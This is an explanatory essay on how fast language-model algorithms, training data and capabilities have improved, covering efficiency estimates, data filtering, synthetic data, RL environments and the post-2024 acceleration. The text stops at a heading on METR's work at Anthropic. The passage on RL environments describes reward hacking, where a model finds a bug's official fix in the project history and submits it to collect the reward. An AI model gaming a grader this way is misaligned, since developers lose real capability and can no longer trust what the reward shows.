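For several years, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI who worked on both that paper and the 2025 one, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 and raised the best guess to about tenfold a year, counting post-training. As of late November, Epoch AI's topic page, *AI software progress*, listed no newer overall rate.

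Two newer studies are narrower and give lower figures. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

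| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark capability, mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 1–50 across Llama families |
| Scher | Reaching a level others have already reached | 20-fold | 2–200 (80%) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2–50 (80%) |
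| Patel and Han | Small models, public recipes and data | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2's prediction error | 2.5-fold | None given |

Scher's 20-fold estimate is a judgment based on earlier literature as well as the fitted slopes. The interval for the 2024 paper comes from a later recalculation with updated data and is much wider than the original interval. Patel and Han's narrow interval covers only the noise in their experiment, and they expect the real uncertainty to be greater.

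Ho's main argument for "several times a year" is that different approaches agree. A direct comparison also supports it. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho derives a rate of two- to fivefold a year from models of this kind. The agreement between approaches is weaker evidence than it seems, because the studies of recent models rely on overlapping compute estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, and errors in those estimates would affect several results at once.

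### Why the estimates are so uncertain

Every observational estimate needs each model's training compute, capability and release date, but leading developers mostly keep training compute secret. Scher had to leave out proprietary models without good compute estimates, including OpenAI's o1, which may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute. Including o1 could have removed Grok 3 from the record line and flattened that slope.

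Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, objected in the comments to Scher's essay that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving its results. Scher reran the analysis without them, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that the original objection was wrong. Shah's broader complaint still holds, because small choices about the data change the average considerably.

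Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues left it out, and later studies capture only part of it because companies publish too little about how much compute it uses. Anthropic has given an informal estimate of threefold a year but did not explain it. The omission is serious because, on some benchmarks, the first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute, though they also moved some of the compute from training to inference.

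Training aimed at benchmarks and test questions that leak into training data also make software progress look faster than it is for ordinary work. Ho thinks this calls for only a slight downward correction, because some of the gains carry over to other tasks, but gives no number.

The most damaging criticism concerns the statistical method. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) points out that the 2024 paper assumes that all developers have equally good software in a given year. Leading companies have better software than most universities, and they choose how much compute and data to use partly based on how good their software is.

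In a simplified form of the 2024 model, with L for a model's prediction error and D for the amount of training data,

ln L = constant − β ln D − β_year × year

One year of progress then lowers the error as much as multiplying the data by exp(β_year/β). If developers with better software can compete using less data, some models trained on little data will do surprisingly well. Data will then seem to matter less than it does, so the estimate of β will be too low and the rate β_year/β too high. If the companies with the best software also use the most data, the estimate of β will be too high and the rate too low.

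In a simulation with a true rate of 45 percent a year, Whitfill's estimates ranged from 16.5 to 93 percent, depending on the direction of this correlation. There is some evidence that published estimates are too high. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give β ≈ 0.37, while the 2024 paper found about 0.04, roughly a ninth of that. Because the rate is an exponent, a ninefold overstatement would reduce a threefold yearly gain to 3^(1/9), or about 13 percent. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the two kinds of study differ in other ways. The original paper attributed the discrepancy to the size of the models in its data.

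### Looking for the algorithms behind the gains

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year would compound to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with rather similar designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the innovations that could account for gains of this size.

They started from a small Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable numbers. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all current language models. In it, each token can draw directly on every earlier token. The LSTM, the leading design before it, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed memory of the earlier text.

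The team replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the simple formula applied inside each layer, improved efficiency by 17 percent, and different schedules for adjusting the learning rate changed it by less than 5 percent. Better placement of the step that keeps internal values in a stable range improved efficiency by 87 percent. The Adam optimizer, which sets the size of each training update, was a little under twice as efficient as its predecessor.

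The gains also did not multiply. Four of the improvements should together have made the Transformer 3.4 times as efficient, but they made it only 1.33 times as efficient. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine performs worse there than it did in the Model T, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed. Papers that introduced these techniques also tended to report larger gains than later papers that tested them. Including published estimates for techniques the team did not test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale was below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 paper implied about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

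The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at around 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Modern and original Transformers, by contrast, improved with compute at almost the same rate.

The benefit of changing how developers divide compute between model size and data also depended on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and data should grow together. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute in the range that Kaplan's team had tested, but much more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues derived this effect mathematically from the Chinchilla results, without running new experiments.

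### How a steeper slope compounds

The two measurements are enough to show why scale matters so much. Between them, compute rose 30-fold and the Transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 to 26, or about 4.1-fold. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, the exponent is

ln(26/6.3) / ln(30) ≈ 0.42

Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the advantage by 10^0.42, or about 2.6. Going from 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10²³ FLOP takes about six and a half tenfold increases, which raise an advantage of 26 to about 14,000. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to many more points and reached the same order of magnitude. They estimate a 21,400-fold gain over an LSTM at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, including a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token.

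Of that total, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846, the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, and everything else combined a factor of about 2.6. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 91 percent of the gain when measured in logarithms.

Developers made each of these changes once, in 2017 and 2022, but the measured gain keeps growing as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of identical Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency improves by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to a slightly older Transformer. The statement that "algorithms improve threefold a year" therefore has no definite meaning without a reference algorithm and an amount of compute.

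At the scale of the largest runs of 2023, the decomposition yields a gain of 6,930-fold since 2012, or 2.23-fold a year. The 2024 paper's total of 22,000-fold is about 3 times as large, and better data and untested techniques could account for the difference. The match is only weak support for the decomposition, because the 2024 estimate has an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year and a very wide range of totals would have fitted it. In a revised version, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 3,360-fold, with a sensitivity range from 485 to 35,860, and still attribute 88 percent of it to the two changes.

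### Testing the extrapolation

The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. Reaching 10²³ requires extending the Transformer trend by five orders of magnitude and the LSTM trend by six, which magnifies small errors in the slope. If the exponent were 0.32 instead of 0.42, the advantage at 10²³ FLOP would be about 3,000-fold, and if it were 0.52, more than 60,000-fold. If the advantage stopped widening at 10²⁰ FLOP, it would stay below 800-fold.

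Other estimates allow a partial check of the extrapolation at intermediate scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a 91-fold advantage for the Transformer at the training scale of 2017. The 2024 paper attributed a 60-fold gain to the switch to the Transformer, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The extrapolated figure is the highest of the three, which suggests that the extrapolated line may be too steep. All three are well above the 6.3-fold advantage measured at 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the advantage almost certainly grows with scale. The check stops at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, four orders of magnitude below 10²³.

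Unequal tuning may have exaggerated the difference. Thousands of researchers have spent years finding good settings for Transformers, and hardly anyone has done so for large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change its slope. They note that the optimizer that preceded Adam long seemed far worse for training Transformers, until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap. Their tests may also have understated the difference, because the models read passages of only 128 tokens and the LSTM's compressed memory probably does worse on longer ones.

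Most earlier scaling studies found that the choice of architecture or optimizer barely affects the slope, but one study of speech models found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the figure of 21,400 could easily be several times too high or too low. The experiments also provide no direct evidence about frontier runs in 2026, which are far larger than 10²³ FLOP.

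### Byrnes's accounting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used this work to argue that most claims of rapid algorithmic progress are misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year.

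Byrnes puts other advances in separate categories. Techniques that let models handle long texts are probably very important, but Byrnes found no way to quantify them. Engineering work that gets more out of particular chips can save a lot, but only until the chips are fully used. Better data has clearly helped. Reinforcement learning and the ability to process images gave models new capabilities, which a single efficiency figure describes poorly.

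This conflicts with an estimate from inside the industry. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be roughly a 16,000-fold improvement, which Byrnes does not find believable. Double counting may explain part of the gap. If a company buys more chips, the larger network may run less efficiently until engineers restore the old efficiency. The company might count their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an estimate of computing power that counts all the new chips at the old efficiency already includes that gain. Alternatively, Amodei may have meant only the current rate and think that earlier progress was slower, though Byrnes doubts it.

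As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a project by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the 600-fold reduction could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from data.

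The total is based on two training runs, but the breakdown is guesswork, and other breakdowns would fit the total equally well. Excluding hardware leaves a 100-fold software gain over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a much larger gain, 700-fold, over nearly the same period, perhaps partly because they measure prediction error while Byrnes measures test scores.

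Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models, and his argument depends on a narrow definition of an algorithm, but the experiments support it fairly well under that definition. Patel and Han found that the public recipes of 2025 were 3.7 times as efficient as GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a gain of 24% a year. Neither they nor Gundlach and colleagues could test what leading companies keep secret, and both ran experiments too small to show much of the improvement that depends on scale.

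### The NanoGPT speed-run

The NanoGPT speed-run, a public contest, offers a more detailed record of how progress happens. Participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible, and each new record builds on the last. In April 2026 METR published *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, which classified the contributions by depth.

Some records came from shallow changes, such as installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library, or halving a single setting. Others came from deeper ideas, such as the Muon optimizer in record 3. Deep ideas were still appearing at record 58, which used a new form of attention (the mechanism by which tokens draw on each other). This is some evidence against the view that researchers quickly use up the good ideas for a given problem.

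The contest is a poor guide to how fast algorithms improve at the frontier, though. Participants optimize one tiny model for one target, and an improvement there may not help at all in a model many thousands of times larger. Shorter training times also reflect better use of the hardware as well as better algorithms. The PyTorch upgrade, for example, made training about 9 percent faster without reducing the number of operations the model needs.

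AI agents now compete as well. On a version of the contest that counts training steps, the AI company Prime Intellect started agents from a baseline of 3,290 steps, when the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82 percent of the gap to the human record. METR warns that relevant ideas from public code and papers may already be in a model's training data, so it is uncertain how much of this was discovery. In a later note, METR says that such contributions are hard to compare with human effort and that people mostly report the successes.

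### Progress at the frontier and catching up with it

The estimates disagree partly because they answer different questions. Scher distinguishes catch-up efficiency from frontier efficiency. Catch-up efficiency is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after it is first reached. Frontier efficiency is how much software improvements raise the best capability achievable with a given amount of compute.

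The fixed-capability method measures catch-up directly. Frontier efficiency can't be measured directly because it depends on how good a model from, say, 2020 would have been if its developer had trained it with the compute of 2026. Researchers approximate this by training old designs at several sizes and extrapolating, as Gundlach and colleagues did, or by fitting a statistical model.

Catching up with a leading model usually costs less than building a better one. Followers can train on the stronger model's outputs, know that the goal is achievable, and often know roughly how the leader got there. A 20-fold yearly fall in the cost of matching GPT-5 is therefore compatible with much slower progress in building a better model.

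Scale-dependent improvements have the opposite effect, because they help large developers more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress over the whole period was only about 20-fold for a developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with thousands at the frontier. If algorithms were all that mattered, small developers would fall further behind as compute grew. In Scher's data, however, they catch up quickly, so distillation, better data and training aimed at benchmarks probably account for much of their progress.

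Scher and Shah disagreed about method but made similar forecasts for catch-up. Shah predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the Artificial Analysis index would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, and Scher considered that quite likely. Shah added that the index would probably overstate the true gain.

No one can make a comparable forecast for the frontier from public data, because the companies run the relevant experiments internally. Cunningham and colleagues call the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in the leading labs one of the largest unknowns in the economics of AI research, and ask the companies to publish it.

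## How much of the progress comes from better data?

Better training data contributes to software progress, but forecasters usually credit that progress to algorithms. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of what they count as algorithmic progress comes from better data, and that they should model compute, algorithms and data separately.

### Millidge's argument

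Millidge begins by arguing that little besides data has changed. In Millidge's view, the main algorithmic advances of recent years were mid-training (training on selected data between pre-training and post-training) and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both depend heavily on their datasets. Other changes, such as the Muon optimizer, were minor by comparison.

Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which includes large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge also cites the Phi models, which improved a great deal at a fixed size, and the data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI, which each have revenues of around $1 billion.

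These examples don't establish how large the effect is. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger than Llama 2's, so some of its advantage came from more training compute. The suppliers' revenues show that developers value data, but not how much it improves their models. The central judgment rests on experience in the field, and Millidge concedes it is "theoretically just vibes". Some of the gain may also be narrow, because developers choose data that resembles the tests. Millidge expects Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill no benchmark measures.

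Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds the argument plausible, mainly because synthetic data and distillation can save so much compute. But Ho has some doubt because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find fast progress. One, by Ho and colleagues, found a sixfold yearly gain. That result is evidence against distillation as the whole explanation, but it barely weakens Millidge's argument, since the remaining models also benefited from better web text, expert examples and RL environments. The exclusion is probably also incomplete. Ho sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a frontier model in its day, from GPT-4.5.

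The decomposition by Gundlach and colleagues left only about a threefold gain between 2012 and 2023 unexplained. This does not necessarily limit data's contribution, because their experiments measured prediction error, and better data may matter more for performance on tasks. Fogelson, a co-author, says the paper does not claim that data fills the gap or explains broader improvements in capability.

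### The same recipe on old and new data

Millidge proposed a direct test, which is to train an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data, using the same compute each time. Repeating the test at several scales would show whether the gain from the new recipe or the new data grows or shrinks with compute.

Patel and Han ran such an experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They used one public recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The matching corpora (bodies of text) started with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and ended with UltraFineWeb, a filtered selection from scrapes of the whole web. They trained combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP and looked for the best model size at each budget. Prediction errors on different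 corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the newer recipe to a 3.7-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain, so Millidge was right at this amount of compute.

The split is only approximate. Multiplying the two gains gives 44, but replacing both the 2019 recipe and the 2019 corpus with those of 2025 yielded only about a 15-fold gain (1.57-fold a year for six years). The two gains therefore partly overlap, or the measurements are noisy. A coding benchmark could also have produced a very different result. The Pile, a corpus rich in code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English.

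Evidence from larger models is less complete. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports runs in which Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), each on a trillion tokens from one of three filtered web corpora. Their average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. Each run used about 5 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much as the largest in Patel and Han's experiment. The 7-point spread was larger than the gain from the architectural change the paper studies. The choice of corpus clearly still matters at that size, but none of the runs used an old corpus or recipe, so they don't show how much of the progress since 2019 came from data.

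### Filtering and mixing web text

Much of the newer corpora's advantage in these experiments comes from filtering. Developers usually start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They use simple rules to remove pages that are highly repetitive, are in the wrong language or contain almost no ordinary words. They then delete duplicates and use a small classifier to score the remaining pages for quality. The classifier can learn to predict which documents will improve a model's performance.

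Developers also test different mixtures of sources. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centric models, compared three English web corpora by training models of four sizes on each, partly to see whether the best corpus depended on model size.

Filtering data can save a lot of training. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training*, a blog post arguing for more investment in data, credits the filtering behind the FineWeb-Edu corpus with a roughly eightfold gain in token efficiency. But FineWeb-Edu came last of the three corpora in Nvidia's runs, so other methods of selecting text worked better, at least for those tasks.

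Filtering training data helps less as compute grows, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). The paper compares a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl with five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1 percent of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when compute was low, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more learned more from it than from any filtered version. A long run on a small filtered corpus has to repeat the same pages many times, while the discarded pages still contain new information.

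Large models also benefited, surprisingly, from deliberately scrambled text. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order to the training data, models with 330 million parameters eventually did better than without them. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" next to "Paris" often enough to be useful.

Based on training runs with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, researchers predict that training on a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens could overtake training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP. This threshold is very uncertain because the full crawl is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample. A run of that size would take about 18 years even if every chip that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 performed 10¹⁵ operations a second without interruption.

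Frontier developers therefore still have good reason to filter, though probably less strictly than developers of small models. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale while the advantage of strict filtering shrinks, so data's two-thirds share in Patel and Han's experiment probably overstates what filtering contributes at the frontier. But the experiment left out synthetic data, expert examples and RL environments, which could raise data's share.

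### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes, commonly by rewriting existing web pages. *Physics of Language Models* describes experiments in which a model that had seen a fact 100 times in the same words often could not answer questions about it. The model could use the fact when the training text expressed it in varied ways. Rewriting can therefore make a document more useful without adding any information about the world.

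Rewriting can also recover text that a filter would discard. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriting model with rewards for both quality and faithfulness to the original page. The faithfulness reward matters because synthetic text can drift from the facts. Synthetic text also tends to be less varied than human writing. Models trained carelessly on it may repeat errors and forget rare information.

Checking answers reduces this risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models trained on millions of their own reasoning chains, in which each step could be verified. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can then learn from the one correct solution.

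In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on the output of a stronger model, the teacher. Ordinary text shows only which word came next. A teacher can also supply the probability it gives to every other word, so the student learns which alternatives are nearly right and which are absurd. A developer with access only to the teacher's answers can train on those, but each example contains less information.

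DistilBERT, an early example, is a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. That is a 33-fold saving only for a developer who didn't have to train BERT, the "teacher" model. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3 more, and the whole project used 103. If ten "student" models share one BERT, each accounts for 13 units including its share of the teacher, roughly an eightfold saving.

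The same accounting problem affects synthetic data in general. Distillation also lowers the cost of using models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes to distillation most of the roughly threefold yearly improvement in the efficiency of running open models.

Patel goes further in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, inferring from how quickly open models catch up that data is the real driver of progress. Followers can copy a leading model's knowledge by training on its answers, but they cannot copy its developer's training tricks this way. The inference is weak, because algorithms also spread through published papers, released code and researchers who change jobs. What lets a follower catch up may also differ from what moved the frontier forward.

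### Expert examples and reinforcement learning environments

Companies also pay professionals to write material that the web lacks. A lawyer may draft a securities filing, explain the reasoning behind it and write criteria for grading other attempts. The company can then train a model to imitate the example, and use the criteria to grade the model's attempts in an RL environment.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment startups for an Epoch AI essay, which describes an environment built around a software bug. The environment contains an operating system, programming tools and a copy of a software project from before the bug was fixed. The model receives a written request to fix the bug, then reads files, edits the code and runs commands until it is finished. A grader then runs the project's tests. The reward is 1 if the tests that failed because of the bug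 now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Otherwise, it is 0.

The model attempts the task many times, and GRPO, a widely used training method, compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.03, so each success has an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts slightly less likely. If all 64 fail or all succeed, there is no difference between them to learn from.

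For reinforcement learning, developers want tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and they may drop a task once the model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. Expert examples can teach a model to succeed sometimes, so that reinforcement learning can take over.

A poorly designed grader can ruin a coding task. If the copied project still contains its later history, the model may look up the official fix and submit it, earning the full reward for finding the answer instead of writing code. Barber and Denain's interviewees named this problem, called reward hacking, as a top concern. Most put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and one startup estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a bad task can waste more money in training than it cost to buy.

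Reinforcement learning (RL) is also hard to classify as either data or algorithms. The tasks are data, the rule for updating the model is an algorithm, and the model's attempts are new training material that takes compute to produce. Patel calls RL a kind of synthetic data generation. Millidge lists it among the algorithmic breakthroughs but says it is substantially a data breakthrough too, because better pre-trained models succeed often enough to earn rewards. A fair test of the data's contribution would keep the RL algorithm fixed and compare old environments with new ones at several scales. Patel and Han did not attempt this, although they believe that much of the progress of the past two years came from RL.

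### What developers spend on data

The most detailed figures come from Mercor, a startup that hires professionals to train AI models. It had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models), according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. The half-year total was 70 percent more than in all of 2025. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026, in Chinese). In November investors valued the company at $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

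Chinese developers also buy data from American suppliers. The six largest developers spend about $500 million a year with them, according to Forbes reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

Nobody has published reliable totals for spending on data. The press feature *Feeding the machine* gives a rough industry estimate of more than $10 billion a year, mostly from about five companies, which would be around $2 billion each. Sean Cai, in a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), puts spending at $10 billion to $15 billion for each developer but doesn't say what that includes. If it means payments to outside suppliers, it is probably far too high, because in June 2026 the annualized revenue of Mercor, one such supplier, was only $2 billion from all its customers.

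Developers spend much more on compute than on data. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. In 2025, the company discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Even $2 billion would be only about a sixth of a year's spending on compute for these purposes at that rate.

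But payments to suppliers are a poor measure of how much data contributes. Filtering a corpus or generating synthetic text mostly takes researchers' time and compute, which companies record as research spending. As AI models improve, they can also write and check more of the tasks, so environments may get better without payments to human experts rising as much.

### Is human-written text running out?

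*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) cites a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI that developers would exhaust the high-quality text on the public internet between 2026 and 2032. They estimated the available stock at 200 trillion to 500 trillion tokens. Patel estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest training sets may already be close to the lower estimate of the stock.

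How soon text runs out depends on how strictly developers filter it. One heavily filtered corpus contains 3.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb from DeepMind's Chinchilla study, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 20 trillion. Repeating text helps, but returns start to diminish after about four passes, and four passes over this corpus give only about 15 trillion tokens. Looser filters would provide more text, but of lower average quality.

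Models can also learn more from the same text when trained with more compute, up to a point. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) tested this on 200 million tokens. With better regularization, which discourages a network from memorizing its training text, models learned as much as they would have from 2.29 times as many tokens with a standard recipe. Combining several models as well raised the factor to 5.17. Both improvements are algorithmic but reduce the need for data, which is another reason the effects of algorithms and data are hard to separate.

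The standard scaling formula implies that simply making a model larger has a similar limit:

prediction error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the model-size term is about 0.82 times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would remove the model-size term, so the data term could be 1.82 times as large without increasing the error. That reduces the amount of text needed by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten.

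So far, progress shows little sign of halting. By one estimate, the prediction error of OpenAI's pre-trained models on the company's own code has fallen much faster since early 2026 than before. Developers have also turned to other sources of data, including licensed private archives and, in Anthropic's case, scanned books. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, video could add 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ tokens, at least several times the stock of text. However, a frame of video conveys less meaning than a paragraph.

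These replacements cost far more than scraping the web. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue predicts that annual spending on data will exceed $100 billion by 2030, about ten times the rough estimate in *Feeding the machine*. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that losing the supply of human data would slow progress but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce better solutions than people do. This argument is most convincing in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. In work that depends on judgment, developers still need people to write examples or grading criteria. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maintaining quality was the main obstacle to producing more.

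## Why did progress speed up after 2024?

Reasoning models brought one acceleration in late 2024, which appears in several public measures. Anthropic's models then began to improve roughly twice as fast from about October 2025, and METR attributes most of that speed-up to the company's use of AI in its own research. The evidence for the 2024 acceleration is stronger, mainly because outsiders can check it. Steady growth in compute, algorithms and data can't explain why the best models began to improve faster, because all three were already improving well before 2024.

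### Testing for an acceleration

Two or three lucky releases can make progress appear to speed up. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI looked for a real change in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date. They fitted each curve to the early releases only, checked how well it predicted scores over the next six months, then added the next release and repeated this. The test penalizes curves that bend only to fit noise.

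A single straight line predicted progress poorly on three of the four measures. The best predictor across those three was a pair of lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well. The data up to April 2026 were not enough to show whether progress had shifted to a faster but steady pace, as the two lines imply, or keeps getting faster, as the curves imply.

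WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The acceleration is well established for that kind of work and much less certain for anything else.

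### Growth from a small base

Within a few months in late 2024, developers began using more reinforcement learning in post-training, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and each answer took more compute. Epoch AI's test can't separate the effects of these changes.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, yet OpenAI's figures show that their pre-trained versions have about the same perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it used little held-out text. "Almost entirely" may therefore be too strong, but the figures are consistent with Epoch AI's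 finding about when the pace changed.

RL could raise capability so quickly because developers had used very little compute for it. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pre-training and 1 for RL. Increasing RL tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase brings the total to 200, and a third brings it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total. Training compute usually grows fivefold a year, so the third increase would take a little over a year, while the first two could happen within months. Once RL uses most of the training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total.

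Longer reasoning has a similar limit. When answers are short, letting a model write ten times as much before it answers takes little extra computing power. But each further tenfold increase multiplies the computing power needed per answer by ten, and chips were already scarce in 2026.

*METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on METR's first update of 2026, predicts that growth in time horizons will slow once RL takes a sizable share of compute. Time horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about 3.3-fold before. In one scenario, the slowdown begins in 2026 and growth returns to its old pace in 2027. Models would still stay about two years ahead of the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months lengthens the time horizon about 116-fold, compared with 11-fold at the old rate.

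By November 2026, neither METR's time horizons nor the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a slowdown. The argument about RL could still be right, because another source of progress may have taken over as the gains from RL faded. One candidate is pre-training, which began to improve again at OpenAI with GPT-5.3. The other is the use of AI to help with the research, and METR's investigation of Anthropic provides the best evidence on this.

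### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

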